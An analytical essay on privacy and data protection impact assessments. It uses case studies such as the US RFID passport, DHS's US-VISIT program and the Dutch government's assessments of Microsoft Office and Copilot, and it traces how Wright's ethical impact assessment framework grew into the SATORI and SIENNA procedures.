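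However, staff who must produce a document by law may come to treat the document as the goal. Clarke raised an early version of this objection when he complained about the "completion" of PIAs at the IRS, and the consultants who reuse the same text for different clients are a symptom of the problem. Fines discourage organisations from leaving forms blank, but they don't necessarily make the answers candid. A project manager who rates a remaining risk as high has to consult the authority, may wait fourteen weeks for its advice, and leaves written evidence that the organisation knew about the danger. A manager who rates it as medium can launch straight away. This difference can influence even an honest manager, because many risks could reasonably be given either rating.

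One argument for threshold assessments is that they keep the number of full assessments down. A team that can rule out a routine project in an hour has more time for one that could do serious harm, and staff are less likely to see the exercise as pointless. The American system, which has no test of risk, illustrates the problem. But the people who fill in the threshold form are usually the ones who want the project to go ahead. Public lists help because a manager can't easily dispute an entry that names the exact kind of processing. However, a list can only include kinds of processing that regulators already know about, and the EU's would go up to three years between reviews.

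Another reply is that staff take more care if a regulator will read their work. This is plausible, but it depends on which assessments the regulator sees. Under Article 36, the regulator is least likely to see those in which staff underestimated the risk. Canada avoids this problem by sending assessments to the commissioner whatever their scores, but this creates a lot of reading for an office that can only advise. Wright's random sample would require less.

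Courts are a weaker check on quality. Under the High Court's test, an assessment copied from the last project would probably pass, provided that it contained nothing plainly false and was not clearly inadequate. Repealing the duty would not improve such assessments, because organisations that now write them for show could stop writing them. There is a stronger case for keeping the duty and checking more assessments, especially those that identify no concerns.

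## Do assessments change what gets built?

The canteen example, in which a school dropped its cameras after an assessment, is invented, so it is not evidence that assessments change what gets built. In a real organisation, a completed form does not show that the assessment affected the project. Better evidence would be that the organisation changed a design or abandoned a project because of the assessment, or that fewer people were harmed.

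A changed design is the easiest effect of an assessment to check, provided that someone kept the earlier version and recorded the reason for the change. US federal agencies should have such records, because guidance from 2003 tells them to state in each PIA what choices they made "as a result of performing the PIA". Abandoned projects are harder to find, because few companies announce a product they have decided not to build. To measure an assessment's effect on harm, a researcher would need to compare similar projects with and without assessments and follow the people affected for years.

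Researchers have mostly asked professionals how they carry out privacy impact assessments and what they think of them. They have rarely measured whether the assessments change what gets built, and the evidence on that comes from a few case studies.

### What professionals report

Samuel Wairimu, Leonardo Horn Iwaya and Ala Sarah Alaqra of Karlstad University in Sweden interviewed 26 professionals from 17 countries for *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments*. They held the interviews by video between February and April 2025, and each lasted about an hour. The participants included lawyers, consultants, engineers and data protection officers, and 19 of the 26 were in Europe. Some had carried out two or three assessments, and one had carried out about a thousand.

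The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and those participants' referrals, and they don't claim that the results apply to the whole profession. They also relied on people's descriptions of their own work. Such descriptions normally make the work look better than it is, so the unflattering answers deserve some weight, although consultants may have reason to portray their clients as careless.

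| What participants reported | Number |
|---|---|
| They use a method developed for their own organisation or clients | 14 of 26 |
| They rarely or never involve the people affected | 11 of the 21 who discussed it |
| They have no explicit criterion for a good assessment | 12 of 26 |
| They assess trade-offs between conflicting goals | 9 of the 25 who discussed it |
| They don't publish assessments outside the organisation | 10 of the 21 who discussed it |

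A home-made method may suit an organisation better than a regulator's, and several participants had adapted theirs from official ones. But home-made methods make assessments hard to compare and give clients little to judge a poor assessment against. They also leave a lot to individual judgement. Half of the 22 participants who explained how they find risks rely on brainstorming, discussion and professional experience.

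Participants had doubts about the scores too. One, who combines numbers with labels such as "high" and "low", said that scoring is subjective in practice. Another thought the numbers were not meaningfully precise. A third complained that commercial software produces ratings without objective evidence.

Five participants said that organisations mostly carry out assessments as an afterthought, when changes are harder to make. What happens after the assessment matters just as much for the design. Of the 11 participants who discussed checking that promised changes are made, six follow up themselves and one negotiates audit rights. The other four could see little or nothing of what the organisation did next, or took no part in it. One consultant said that clients put the finished DPIA aside and forget it.

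The interviewers' guide included a question about whether the outcome of the assessment led to changes in the system, but the published results give no count of the answers. Two participants came close to answering it. One said the organisation would stop a project if the whole project turned out to be high risk, and another said they block activities whose risks are too high. Neither said how often this happens.

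When asked about benefits, 24 participants mainly described what the organisation gains. Eleven mentioned compliance and governance, and eight mentioned visibility, meaning that managers learn what their own organisation does with data. Visibility is a benefit because nobody can redesign a data flow they don't know about, but an organisation can gain it without changing anything. Fifteen participants also named benefits for the people affected, and nine of these said assessments identify risks and lead to mitigations.

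Trade-offs arise when one good aim gets in the way of another, for example when a team wants to collect little data but needs a lot to train an accurate AI model. Seven participants leave such decisions to the company. One has never assessed a trade-off and thinks doing so would only add to the burden.

### What 45 studies add up to

The interviews fit a wider pattern. *Privacy Impact Assessments in the Wild* (Iwaya, Alaqra and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the research on PIAs in real organisations. Iwaya and Alaqra also worked on the interview study, so the two are not fully independent. A search in November 2023 found 746 records, of which 45 qualified. Because it was a scoping review, which maps a field, it included opinion pieces and personal accounts as well as formal research.

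Thirty of the 45 studies collected their own data. Only four of these used surveys, and most of the qualitative ones didn't explain how the researchers analysed their material. The survey with the best sample, from 2013, had answers from 17 of the EU's 27 data protection authorities. But it asked regulators for their opinions, which are weaker evidence than a comparison of designs before and after an assessment.

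Iwaya and colleagues describe the results as contradictory on whether PIAs are effective, whether the law should require them, how to shorten them without losing rigour, and whether an assessor can be truly independent. Some of these are differences of opinion more than conflicting measurements. For instance, experts in some studies agree that the benefits of a PIA far outweigh the costs, while other writers find little evidence that PIAs achieve their goals. Both can be true, because experts can be confident about something that nobody has measured.

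The review sorts what the studies report into 13 positive and 17 negative themes. The most common positive theme is legal compliance and communication with regulators, and protecting people from harm comes third. The themes are ranked by how often writers mention them, which may differ from how often they occur in practice. The research is too limited to show whether PIAs work.

### Two agencies with the same duty

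In the mid-2000s, two American departments planned to put RFID chips, which a machine can read by radio without touching them, in travel documents. The E-Government Act required both departments to carry out PIAs. They had the same official guidance, and neither faced much oversight from Congress or the White House. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) examines why the requirement worked so much better in one department than in the other.

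The State Department was designing an electronic passport with an RFID chip that would hold the information on the passport's data page and a digital copy of the photograph. The published PIA was seven paragraphs on a page and a half, and it did not discuss RFID, the risks it might create or the alternatives to it.

The obvious risk was skimming, in which a stranger reads the chip without the holder's knowledge. An attacker could use it to track someone or to pick out an American in a crowd. Internal documents that the department later had to release show that officials were discussing the problem by January 2003, but the department did not request tests until February 2005, several months after the PIA. That same month it published a proposed rule, arguing that the chip needed no encryption because it held only what was already printed in the passport. This argument overlooked the fact that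 anyone nearby with a reader could get that information without being shown the passport.

After public criticism, the department added shielding to the cover, a code that locks the chip until an authorised reader opens it, and encryption. The launch slipped by a year. The PIA apparently did not contribute to these substantial changes, but a researcher who counted design changes after PIAs would have recorded a success. By then the department was adding protections to a technology it had already chosen, and it never properly considered whether a passport needed a radio chip.

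The other project belonged to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose US-VISIT program recorded foreign visitors as they entered and left the country. The department wanted to put radio tags in the forms that visitors carried across land borders. Each tag would hold only a number, which officials could match to a record in their database, so anyone who secretly read a tag would learn very little.

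The department's two PIAs from 2004 were 8 and 33 pages long, with details of the data flows and charts of threats and mitigations. Its chief privacy officer, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, also met with privacy and immigration groups, which raised problems such as how visitors could correct wrong information about themselves. According to Bamberger and Mulligan, the issues raised in these meetings influenced later PIAs and the final design.

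The department abandoned the tags in February 2007. Tests had shown that they were unreliable, and a tag could prove only that a form had left the country, not who had carried it. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the PIA process, along with scrutiny from Congress, the public and an outside committee, greatly helped to expose these failings. They may be right, but Congress's auditors had pointed out the main flaw a month earlier, and it would have ended the plan even if the tags had raised no privacy problem.

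Bamberger and Mulligan offer three explanations for the difference between the departments:

- **A privacy officer with power.** The law that created DHS required it to have one. Kelly reported directly to the secretary, Tom Ridge, and kept both the department and the White House from editing the PIAs. At the State Department, the responsible official was an assistant secretary with many other duties, and the post was empty for more than a year from 2005.
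- **Expert staff close to the projects.** Kelly hired lawyers, technologists and people with experience in business, and placed privacy officers inside the operating units. US-VISIT had its own.
- **Outside scrutiny.** Kelly persuaded Ridge to set up an advisory committee of experts, mostly from companies and universities, which set its own agenda and questioned officials about their projects.

The first two explanations are more convincing than the third. DHS announced the committee's first members in February 2005, after publishing both long PIAs, so the committee could have influenced only later work. DHS's *Authentication of ePassports Privacy Impact Assessment* (2006) also lists a separate PIA on recording departures, dated 1 July 2005, the same date as the official notice about the tags. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how the two departments approached PIAs in general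 than of how they assessed the same chip. An interview with Kelly herself was an important source for the comparison.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, described a similar contrast in Senate testimony. CDT (2008) reported that most State Department PIAs were one or two pages long, while those from some other agencies, such as DHS, were 25 to 35 pages. Length is a crude measure of quality, but seven paragraphs are too few to describe a border system's data flows, risks and alternatives.

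Even DHS, the better department, had a patchy record. It published the first US-VISIT assessment on 4 January 2004, as the system went into use. DHS reported that in 2006 it had no complete and current PIA for 76 per cent of the systems that needed one. These self-reported figures need some caution, since the State Department reported PIAs for 151 per cent of its systems. After Kelly left, her post stayed empty for ten months. Her successor had little experience of privacy policy beyond official notices and information requests, and a new central policy office took over some of the privacy office's authority. The legal duty had not changed, but much of its effect at DHS had depended on a few people.

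### The Dutch government and Microsoft

Kelly's power came from her position inside the department, while the Dutch government had power over Microsoft as a very large customer. SLM Rijk, a unit of the Ministry of Justice and Security, negotiates software contracts for all of central government. It also deals with Google and Amazon Web Services, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*, but its dealings with Microsoft show most clearly how an assessment can change a product.

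In 2018 the unit hired Privacy Company, a Dutch consultancy, to assess the version of Microsoft Office that the government used. Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* (2018) puts the number of government workstations at about 300,000. The assessors looked mainly at the diagnostic data that Office sent to Microsoft, which recorded how people used the software. Petri, a technology site, reports that Microsoft told the unit it gathered data on 23,000 to 25,000 types of event.

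The unit agreed an improvement plan with Microsoft before it published the DPIA. According to The Next Web (2018), Microsoft promised customers a tool for viewing the diagnostic data and a "zero-exhaust" setting, but six high risks remained. The two sides agreed new privacy terms in May 2019. According to a government memo published by Privacy-Web (2019), Microsoft then made the most urgent changes and the unit tested them in June. Such testing is rare, and the interviews showed that many assessors never find out whether anyone carried out their recommendations.

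The changes did not reach every product at once. Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019) covers a second round of assessment, including Windows 10, the web version of Office and the mobile apps. WinBuzzer reports that Microsoft had fixed the eight problems from the first round in the desktop version of Office, but not yet in these other products. At least three of the iPhone and iPad apps sent data about their use to an American marketing company that specialised in predicting people's behaviour. The unit advised government bodies to avoid the mobile apps and the web version for the time being. Privacy Company's *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* (2020) reported that Microsoft had promised measures against six high risks in the web version and mobile apps.

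SLM Rijk and SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and schools, have since applied the same process to generative AI. In December 2024 they published assessments of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) describes as a general-purpose AI system that helps staff with summaries and texts. They found four high risks. Privacy-Web lists several problems: Microsoft did not make clear what data it collected about users, people who asked to see their data got incomplete and incomprehensible answers, and Copilot was likely to produce false information about people without users noticing. SURF advised its members not to use Copilot for now.

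By September 2025 Microsoft had taken or announced measures against all four risks. Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025) rated two risks as medium and nine as low, and SURF now accepted limited use. The two medium risks were false personal information and Microsoft's retention of some diagnostic data for 18 months, which the assessors considered excessive. After another reassessment in May 2026, Kimmijser wrote on Microsoft's behalf in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (2026) that the high risks were gone. The same two medium risks remained, and Microsoft still kept diagnostic data for up to 18 months.

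The lower scores in the September update also depend partly on the customers. They hold only if each university or school takes the recommended precautions, such as blocking Copilot's access to the Bing search engine, and a busy institution may not do so.

The Dutch assessors also cannot take credit for every change. Microsoft added a filter to stop Copilot from making judgements about employees based on their messages, and Kimmijser attributes the filter to discussions with works councils around the world. The assessors were not entirely satisfied with it, because customers could not adjust it or switch it off.

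Still, this is better evidence than most of the literature offers. Named products changed after an assessment, the customer tested some of the changes, and the assessors reported where changes were missing. The accounts come from the consultancy, the government and Microsoft, which all have a stake in the story, but other customers can check many of the details. None of them measures whether fewer people were harmed.

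A small organisation could not have achieved this alone. Microsoft has little reason to redesign Office for one school, and few schools could afford an assessment on this scale. The Danish government's assessment of Copilot, *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (Økonomistyrelsen og Statens It, 2026), runs to 245 pages. A shared assessment spreads the cost but doesn't replace local work. De Ranitz explains in *Microsoft Update* that each Dutch institution uses the shared DPIA to help with its own, because only the institution knows what it will do with the software.

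Sharing may also make assessors more candid. One participant in *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* carries out "umbrella" DPIAs of this kind to negotiate with cloud companies. Since the assessment is not about any particular customer, no customer risks a fine for what it reveals, which removes one incentive to understate risks.

### "The assessor judges its own project"

Most assessors work for the organisation whose project they assess, or hope that it will hire them again. In accounts that Iwaya and colleagues reviewed, practitioners admit that their income depends on pleasing the people who pay them. Some describe tense negotiations over the final wording, in which clients try to hide the main problems from potential critics.

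The usual reply is to bring in an outside reviewer. Bamberger and Mulligan cite psychological research on people who have to explain a decision to others whose views they don't know in advance. These people try to anticipate objections and are more willing to change their minds when the evidence changes. This is a good argument for a committee like the one at DHS, though that committee came too late for the first US-VISIT assessments.

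An outsider, however, knows less about the system and depends on staff for information. Flaherty thought someone inside the project should prepare the PIA, and Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledge that independence conflicts with working closely with the project team. A reasonable compromise is for insiders to describe the system and propose changes, and for an outsider to question them before the decision.

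It also matters who pays the outsider. In the Dutch case the government, as the customer, hired consultants to examine the supplier's product, so the consultants could please their client by finding problems. The government wanted to keep using Office, which may have created some pressure to play problems down, but this was still a better arrangement than a supplier paying for a review of its own software.

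Regulators could also audit assessments, and some of the interviewed professionals want them to follow up more. Seven of the 26 complained of weak enforcement, and one said that the authority always blames a lack of resources. Iwaya and colleagues note that the literature reports the same shortage. With few staff, a regulator would learn more by inspecting a few systems than by reading many forms. If a form states that a company deletes records after a month, an inspector has to look in the database to find out whether it does.

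### "The work comes too late"

Once an organisation has chosen a design and signed the contracts, an assessment can change only details, as with the electronic passport. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget made this problem worse by encouraging agencies to publish PIAs only after it had settled their budgets, so the public often saw an assessment after the money was committed.

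Some organisations deal with this by making the assessment part of other routines. One participant in the interview study reviews privacy risks in every sprint, the short cycle in which many software teams plan and build. Another works for a company whose purchasing department must send suppliers privacy questions before buying anything. The timing then depends less on whether a project manager remembers to call the privacy office. But another participant warned that an assessment can be reduced to one or two performance indicators once it becomes part of a broader management process.

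A late assessment can still be useful. Dutch officials already had Office on their computers in 2018, but the assessment still led to changes because Microsoft could alter the software through updates and the government could advise its departments to avoid particular products. A late assessment of a completed building or a national database is much less likely to succeed. It therefore helps to ask what the organisation can still change and what it would do if the supplier refused.

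### "It protects the organisation, not the person"

The interviewed professionals saw even DPIAs as focusing on risks to the organisation, and one benefit they mentioned was avoiding fines.

An organisation's interests often coincide with those of the people whose data it holds, as they do over a data leak, but some harms to those people do not harm the organisation. For example, an employer may benefit from software that judges staff by their messages, and a list of risks to the employer would not include the effect on the staff.

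The more direct remedy is to involve the people affected. Participants who don't do so said that the product was confidential, that there were millions of users, or that the client saw no point. None of these reasons rules out talking to a small group. Six participants consult employee councils, and others have used surveys and focus groups. Employee councils are especially useful because they already exist, know the workplace and can speak for people who would be afraid to complain to their manager.

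But an invitation doesn't guarantee useful answers. In one British case in the review by Iwaya and colleagues, the organisers sent several invitations to civil society groups, but very few came, and those who did had little to contribute. Kelly's meetings in Washington went better, perhaps because she approached groups that already had specific complaints about the programme. Organisations may get more from people if they ask about a concrete plan and show them what can still change.

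### "Nobody outside can read it"

An unpublished assessment may still have influenced a design, but outsiders can't tell. Iwaya and colleagues found reports that private companies publish almost no PIAs and that government agencies often hide theirs in obscure parts of their websites. Of the 21 interviewed professionals who discussed publication, only five said they publish assessments externally.

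A government can keep a PIA secret until it is too late for outsiders to object. In 2006 an American court refused to let EPIC see draft PIAs for an airline passenger screening system because they were part of a decision the government had not yet made. Outside comments could have helped most at that stage.

Organisations have two main arguments for keeping assessments secret. The first is security, which they can usually protect by blacking out sensitive details, as Wright suggests. The second, candour, is harder to address. Staff may be less willing to criticise their own project if they expect the public to read what they write, so compulsory publication could make assessments blander.

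The Dutch government's approach avoids some of this difficulty. It negotiated with Microsoft privately and then published the DPIA, including the risks that remained. Microsoft had time to respond, and other customers could see the problems and the promised changes. For an ordinary company, a summary might be enough if it lists the main risks, the agreed changes and the deadline for each change. The regulator could ask for the full version, and customers could check whether the changes were made on time.

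## How did the structure become ethical impact assessment?

An ethical impact assessment examines a project's effects on a range of ethical values, including privacy. Later European versions build on a framework by David Wright, who also recommended the eleven PIA steps described earlier. The framework appeared online in July 2010 and in print in 2011. In *A framework for the ethical impact assessment of information technology*, Wright (2010) addressed anyone planning a technology, service or policy that might raise ethical questions. He wanted them to consult other people and make changes before launch.

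One of his examples is Google Buzz, a social network that Google launched in February 2010. It automatically connected Gmail users with people they emailed, which could reveal someone's doctor, lover or confidential source. After an outcry, Google changed it within days. A PIA could have caught this problem too, because the harm came from disclosing people's contacts.

Wright's reason for wanting a wider assessment is clearer in the case of a care home that is considering electronic tags for residents with early dementia, who may wander off. The tags would keep residents under constant surveillance, but without them the home might have to keep the doors locked. A resident might refuse the tag in a lucid moment while her adult children insist on it. An assessor could examine the location data thoroughly and still not know whose wishes should count.

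### Four principles and a part on privacy

Wright took his main structure from the four principles in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's medical ethics textbook, and grouped values and issues under each. He drew many of the values from the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. Each heading has a short explanation, followed by questions for the developer or policy-maker.

| Principle | What it requires | Headings under it | One of the questions |
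|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | Letting people act on their own plans, with enough understanding to choose | Dignity; informed consent | "Does the technology compromise or violate human dignity?" |
| Nonmaleficence | Not harming people | Safety; solidarity, inclusion and exclusion; isolation and loss of human contact; discrimination and social sorting | "Does the project or service facilitate social sorting?" |
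| Beneficence | Doing people some good, and balancing benefits against drawbacks | Universal service; accessibility; value sensitive design; sustainability | "Who benefits from the project and in what way?" |
| Justice | Distributing benefits and burdens fairly | Equality and fairness | "Does the project confer benefits on some groups but not on others?" |

Social sorting means classifying people to decide how to treat them, as when an insurer uses profiles to set prices. Value sensitive design means considering values such as privacy and trust while designing a system. It is more a method than a value, and Wright says informed consent is a matter of policy, which is partly why he calls the headings "issues". He describes the list as indicative, so a team can add to it or reword it.

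Wright preferred questions to rules because the right answer depends on the context. Suppose a team is asked whether it has done anything to reach people who don't use the internet, and it answers "no". That answer starts a discussion about whether doing nothing is acceptable for this project. It may be acceptable for a computer game aimed at skilled young players, but much less so for an electronic voting system.

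Privacy and data protection have a separate part with eleven headings, as many as the four principles combined. Seven follow the OECD's data protection guidelines, including accuracy, security, people's access to their own data and limits on collection. The other four cover anonymity and three kinds of privacy that go beyond data: privacy of communications, of the person and of behaviour. The questions are similar to those in PIAs, such as "For how long will the information be retained?" A team that answered them all would have completed much of a PIA.

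### Tools and procedures

A developer could answer the whole list alone in an afternoon. Wright acknowledges the worry that checklists make thinking routine, and his remedy is to have other people discuss the answers and an independent committee review them. He describes several tools for the discussion:

- **Consultations and surveys.** Anyone can respond to a public consultation, but few people do, and most of them have a vested interest. A survey can reach a cross-section of the public, but it mostly collects quick answers from people who may know little about the subject.
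- **Expert workshops.** Representatives of different groups discuss a few issues face to face, and may write a joint report.
- **The ethical matrix.** A table sets the groups affected against three principles: well-being, autonomy and fairness.
- **The ethical Delphi.** Experts exchange arguments anonymously over several rounds and score the importance of each issue.
- **Consensus conferences and citizen panels.** Members of the public question experts or study the options, and then make recommendations. Panels need a lot of time and money, and some subjects may be too technical for them.

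The procedure starts with a briefing paper in which the organisation describes the technology, the ethical issues it foresees, who would gain, who might bear the consequences, and possible remedies. The organisation also sets out the timetable and explains how it will make the final decision. If it intends to go ahead whatever the outcome, Wright thinks it should at least admit this at the start.

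A neutral facilitator then takes the participants through the questions. They have equal access to information and independent experts, and can raise their own issues. The organisation publishes a report, with any dissenting views, and an independent evaluator reviews the process. Later, someone audits whether the organisation carried out the recommendations. If new information undermines them, the participants may have to repeat the process. Wright also wants funding for the technology to depend, as far as possible, on an adequate assessment.

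### What Wright took from the PIA

Wright names the Canadian and British PIA guides among his sources for the method of working through questions. His other sources for it include the ethics questions that the European Commission puts to applicants for research money and the work of Gary Marx, a sociologist who studies surveillance. For the final review, he suggests that assessors "take a leaf out of the ICO PIA manual", the handbook of Britain's Information Commissioner's Office. The manual's last phase is a check that the design features arising from a PIA are in place and work.

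Wright also used the British handbook as one of two models for his step-by-step procedure. The other was a twelve-step scheme for technology assessment by Barbara Skorupinski and Konrad Ott. He finds the idea of consulting stakeholders in the more progressive forms of every kind of impact assessment, including environmental ones, and does not credit it to PIAs in particular.

| Part of the assessment | In a good PIA | In Wright's framework |
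|---|---|---|
| Timing | Early, while the design can still change | The same |
| Finding problems | Questions, and a map of the data flows | Questions about more values, but no map |
| Consultation | The people affected or their representatives | The same, with a neutral facilitator and more tools |
| Response | Mitigations, or dropping the project | Mitigations, alternatives or dropping the project |
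| Review | An outside check, and a check on the promised changes | The same |
| Standard of judgement | Privacy, the law and people's expectations | Four ethical principles as well as privacy |
| Conflicts | Weighing the project's benefits against its effects on privacy | Weighing several values against each other |

A PIA team makes many of its discoveries by using a map to follow the data. An ethical assessment has no similar map for dignity or fairness, so it depends more on who takes part and how well someone has described the technology to them.

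The other large change is that an ethical impact assessment has to deal with conflicts between values. A PIA team also makes trade-offs, but the value it defends is always privacy, and it works out how much privacy the project's benefit is worth. With the dementia tags, the resident's safety, her freedom to go outside, her dignity and her privacy all count as ethical reasons, and some of them conflict. Wright's participants can use Beauchamp and Childress's principles to describe the disagreement, but the principles don't settle it because Wright does not rank them.

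Wright's answer is a procedure in which the facilitator looks for consensus, "but not at any price". He cites a warning from the philosophers Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson that seeking consensus can close a controversial issue too early. If people still disagree, the developer or policy-maker decides which considerations carry most weight and explains the choice. This openly leaves the decision with the organisation proposing the project. Having to give reasons makes an arbitrary decision more embarrassing but can't prevent one.

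### What the ethical questions add in the canteen

The school in the canteen example ended up with payment cards and tills that store only prices. Suppose the school provides free meals as a daily allowance on the card, enough for the cheapest main dish. The office keeps the list of families and the till receives only a balance, so a privacy assessor has little to object to. But when a pupil with no other money picks a more expensive dish, the till beeps and the cashier has to take the plate back, so everyone in the queue can guess that the pupil gets free meals.

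One of Wright's questions under the heading of isolation fits this case: "Is there a risk that use of the technology will be seen as stigmatising"? The pupil is embarrassed because of how the school has set its prices and because the till refuses cards in public. Better access controls would not help, since the problem is not a leak or a misuse of records.

Another of Wright's questions is "Are there offline alternatives to online services?" Some parents may have no bank card, and they would be excluded if they could only top up an account on the website. The school could accept cash at a desk by the canteen door, but the children who queue there would stand out. A desk in the school office, open all morning, would be better.

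For the pupils with only an allowance, the school considers charging the same price for every main dish and setting the allowance to match. An ethical matrix for this proposal might look like this:

| Group | Well-being | Autonomy | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils on free meals | No refusals in front of friends | They can choose any main dish | They have the same choice as everyone else |
| Other pupils | Some may lose an expensive favourite | They have fewer dishes to choose from | They are no worse off than anyone else in the queue |
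| Parents who pay | They can predict the cost | They can no longer save money by asking for a cheap dish | Those whose children eat cheaply pay more than before |
| Kitchen staff | Fewer arguments at the till | They have less freedom in planning menus | They no longer take the blame for the school's prices |

The matrix sets out the decision for the head teacher. It doesn't produce a total, and counting the good and bad entries would be a mistake. Equal choice for the poorer pupils costs some other families money, including families who are only slightly too well off for free meals. A larger allowance would avoid that, but the school would have to find the money. The head teacher can defend either option, but in Wright's scheme has to give reasons for the choice.

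### Surveillance, and a combined assessment

Wright worked on two further extensions of the PIA. In *Constructing a surveillance impact assessment* (2012), he and the political scientist Charles Raab proposed an assessment for surveillance systems. They argued that the process should resemble a PIA, but that assessors should consider a wider range of effects and people.

The case for this is that surveillance can affect people who never appear in a file. A camera over a public square may keep some people away from a demonstration, even if the system deletes every image immediately. Ed Bridges's lawyers complained that the South Wales Police DPIA left out this effect. When people stay away, those who do attend also lose, because their demonstration is smaller, and so does the public, which hears less from them. An assessment that starts from each person's data can easily miss harm to a group.

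The 2010 framework already included questions about who will authorise surveillance, whether there will be signs about the cameras, and how the organisation will stop operators from watching intimate behaviour.

Wright had also ended that paper by suggesting research into a joint privacy and ethical assessment. Wright and Friedewald (2013) took up the idea in *Integrating privacy and ethical impact assessments*. They observed that methods existed for each kind of assessment but nobody had integrated them.

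An organisation that completes the two assessments separately has to describe the project twice, consult many of the same people twice and answer similar questions about purpose, consent and retention. A joint assessment also makes it easier to notice when protecting one value damages another. In the canteen, for instance, deleting the record of what each child bought protects privacy, but it also leaves the school unable to check what a child ate before an allergic reaction.

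The main risk of a combined report is that the legally required part gets lost in a longer document. FC Barcelona's fine shows that a regulator will look for the specific contents of a DPIA, whatever else the organisation has written. The report would therefore need to keep those contents complete and easy to find.

### Two European procedures

Wright's framework contains many questions and tools, and a team could be unsure how many of them to use. SATORI, an EU-funded project, tried to turn ethical assessment into a common European procedure. According to *Periodic Report Summary 3* in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, SATORI had 17 partners from 13 countries and ran from January 2014 to September 2017.

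The result was CEN's *Ethics assessment for research and innovation* (2017). CEN is the European standards committee, but this is a "workshop agreement" among interested parties and not an official standard. Wright was among the people who developed it, as was Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology at the University of Twente. Brey then led the work on a procedure for SIENNA, a later EU project on new technologies, which Brey, King and colleagues (2021), in *Generalised methodology for ethical assessment of emerging technologies*, describe. The two procedures divide the work differently:

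| Stage of a PIA | SATORI | SIENNA |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold assessment | 1. Threshold analysis | No separate step |
| Team and scope | 2. Assessment plan | 1. Subject, aim and scope |
| Description | No separate step | 2. Division of the subject into levels; 3. Description |
| Finding risks | 3. Identification of ethical impacts | 4. Impacts and stakeholders; 5. Ethical issues |
| Judging them | 4. Evaluation of ethical impacts | 6. Analysis; 7. Evaluation |
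| Mitigation | 5. Remedial actions | 7. Recommendations |
| Review | 6. Review and audit | No separate step |

SATORI stays close to the PIA. Its threshold analysis has nine questions, on subjects such as health, personal data, rights, social justice, the environment, military use and misuse. The team scores each question from 1 to 5. Personal data, which took up half the headings in Wright's framework, has one main question out of nine.

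The scoring is cruder than in a DPIA. A 5 means "very likely and/or very high potential severity", so a likely nuisance and an unlikely disaster could get the same number. The team then uses the scores to choose the size of the assessment:

| Size | Ethically significant uses | Score of at least one of them | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | One or two | 2 | An assistant, part-time |
| Medium | Three or four | 3 or 4 | A researcher on the project, full-time |
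| Large | Five or more | 4 or 5 | A senior member of the project or an outside consultant, full-time |

These rules don't assign any of the three sizes of assessment to a project with a single use that scores 5, such as a method that terrorists could easily turn into a weapon. A sensible team would choose the large assessment, but a team in a hurry could point to the number of uses and choose the small one.

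SATORI gives more specific guidance on money than most PIA guides. CEN recommends spending 1 to 10 per cent of the project's budget on the assessment, and no more than 20 per cent. For a €2 million research project, that means €20,000 to €200,000, with a ceiling of €400,000. An assessment team with its own budget is less likely to rush the work.

Outsiders also get involved sooner. If a team finds no ethical issues at the threshold, an independent body should review that conclusion. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an organisation that rates its own risks as low may never have to show anyone its reasoning. The independent body also reviews the plan for a full assessment, and can reject it if some impacts are too severe for the team's resources. However, the outcome of that review stays confidential, and the agreement gives nobody legal power to enforce it.

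To find the impacts, the team reads earlier ethical studies of similar projects and then uses foresight methods, which explore several possible futures. In a small assessment, the team might only scan publications for trends and talk to experts and stakeholders. In a larger one, it could also draw a "futures wheel", a diagram that branches from one change to its direct and indirect consequences. The team puts more of its effort into foresight when the technology is less mature. This is one way to cope with the Collingridge dilemma, though it can't remove the uncertainty.

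As an explicit part of SATORI's evaluation, the team identifies conflicts between values and proposes ways to resolve them. NovaMechanics offers an online tool with the same six steps. Its evaluation form has a space for these conflicts, so it is at least obvious when a team has left it blank.

SIENNA moves further from the PIA. Brey and colleagues designed it mainly for whole fields and types of product, such as gene therapy or humanoid robots, rather than for one organisation's project. They also distinguish between analyses that aim only to understand the ethical issues and the conflicts between them, and analyses that go on to recommend a solution. In their example of a network of security cameras with face recognition, the first kind explains how the cameras threaten privacy and why reducing that threat may also reduce security. The second kind might conclude that the police may use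 the cameras, but only to look for wanted criminals and with safeguards against other uses of the data.

Step 7, in which the analysts reach a judgement and may recommend action, is optional. A SIENNA analysis can therefore improve understanding of a problem without leading to any changes. That would be a failure in a PIA, but it is reasonable for a study of an entire field, which may have no single design to change or manager to change it. In this respect SIENNA is closer to technology assessment than to a PIA.

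### Similar tools with other ancestors

Not every ethical assessment developed from the PIA, as three other tools show.

Palm and Hansson proposed ethical technology assessment in 2006, four years before Wright's framework. Nielsen, Gurzawska and Brey (2015), in *Ethical Impact Assessment and Conventional Impact Assessment*, a comparison written for SATORI, describe it as a cheap way for ethicists to work alongside developers throughout a project. The ethicists use a checklist of nine issues:

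1. the spread and use of information;
2. control, influence and power;
3. social contact;
4. privacy;
5. sustainability;
6. having children;
7. justice, including between the sexes and for minorities;
8. relations between countries;
9. the technology's effect on what people value.

Palm and Hansson wanted ethicists to keep examining what people already know about a technology, and rejected "crystal ball ambitions". Their method belongs to technology assessment. Wright cites it repeatedly and notes that most of its nine issues appear in his own framework, so part of what he added to the PIA came from technology assessment.

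In Brey's anticipatory technology ethics, which dates from 2012, an analyst looks at a technology on three levels because each raises different problems. With face recognition, the technology level covers the general technique of comparing faces, which may work less well for some groups of people. The artefact level covers products, such as a camera on a till, which could be hard for a child in a wheelchair to use. The application level covers a particular use by particular people, such as a school charging pupils for lunch, where the school has to ask whether pupils can really refuse.

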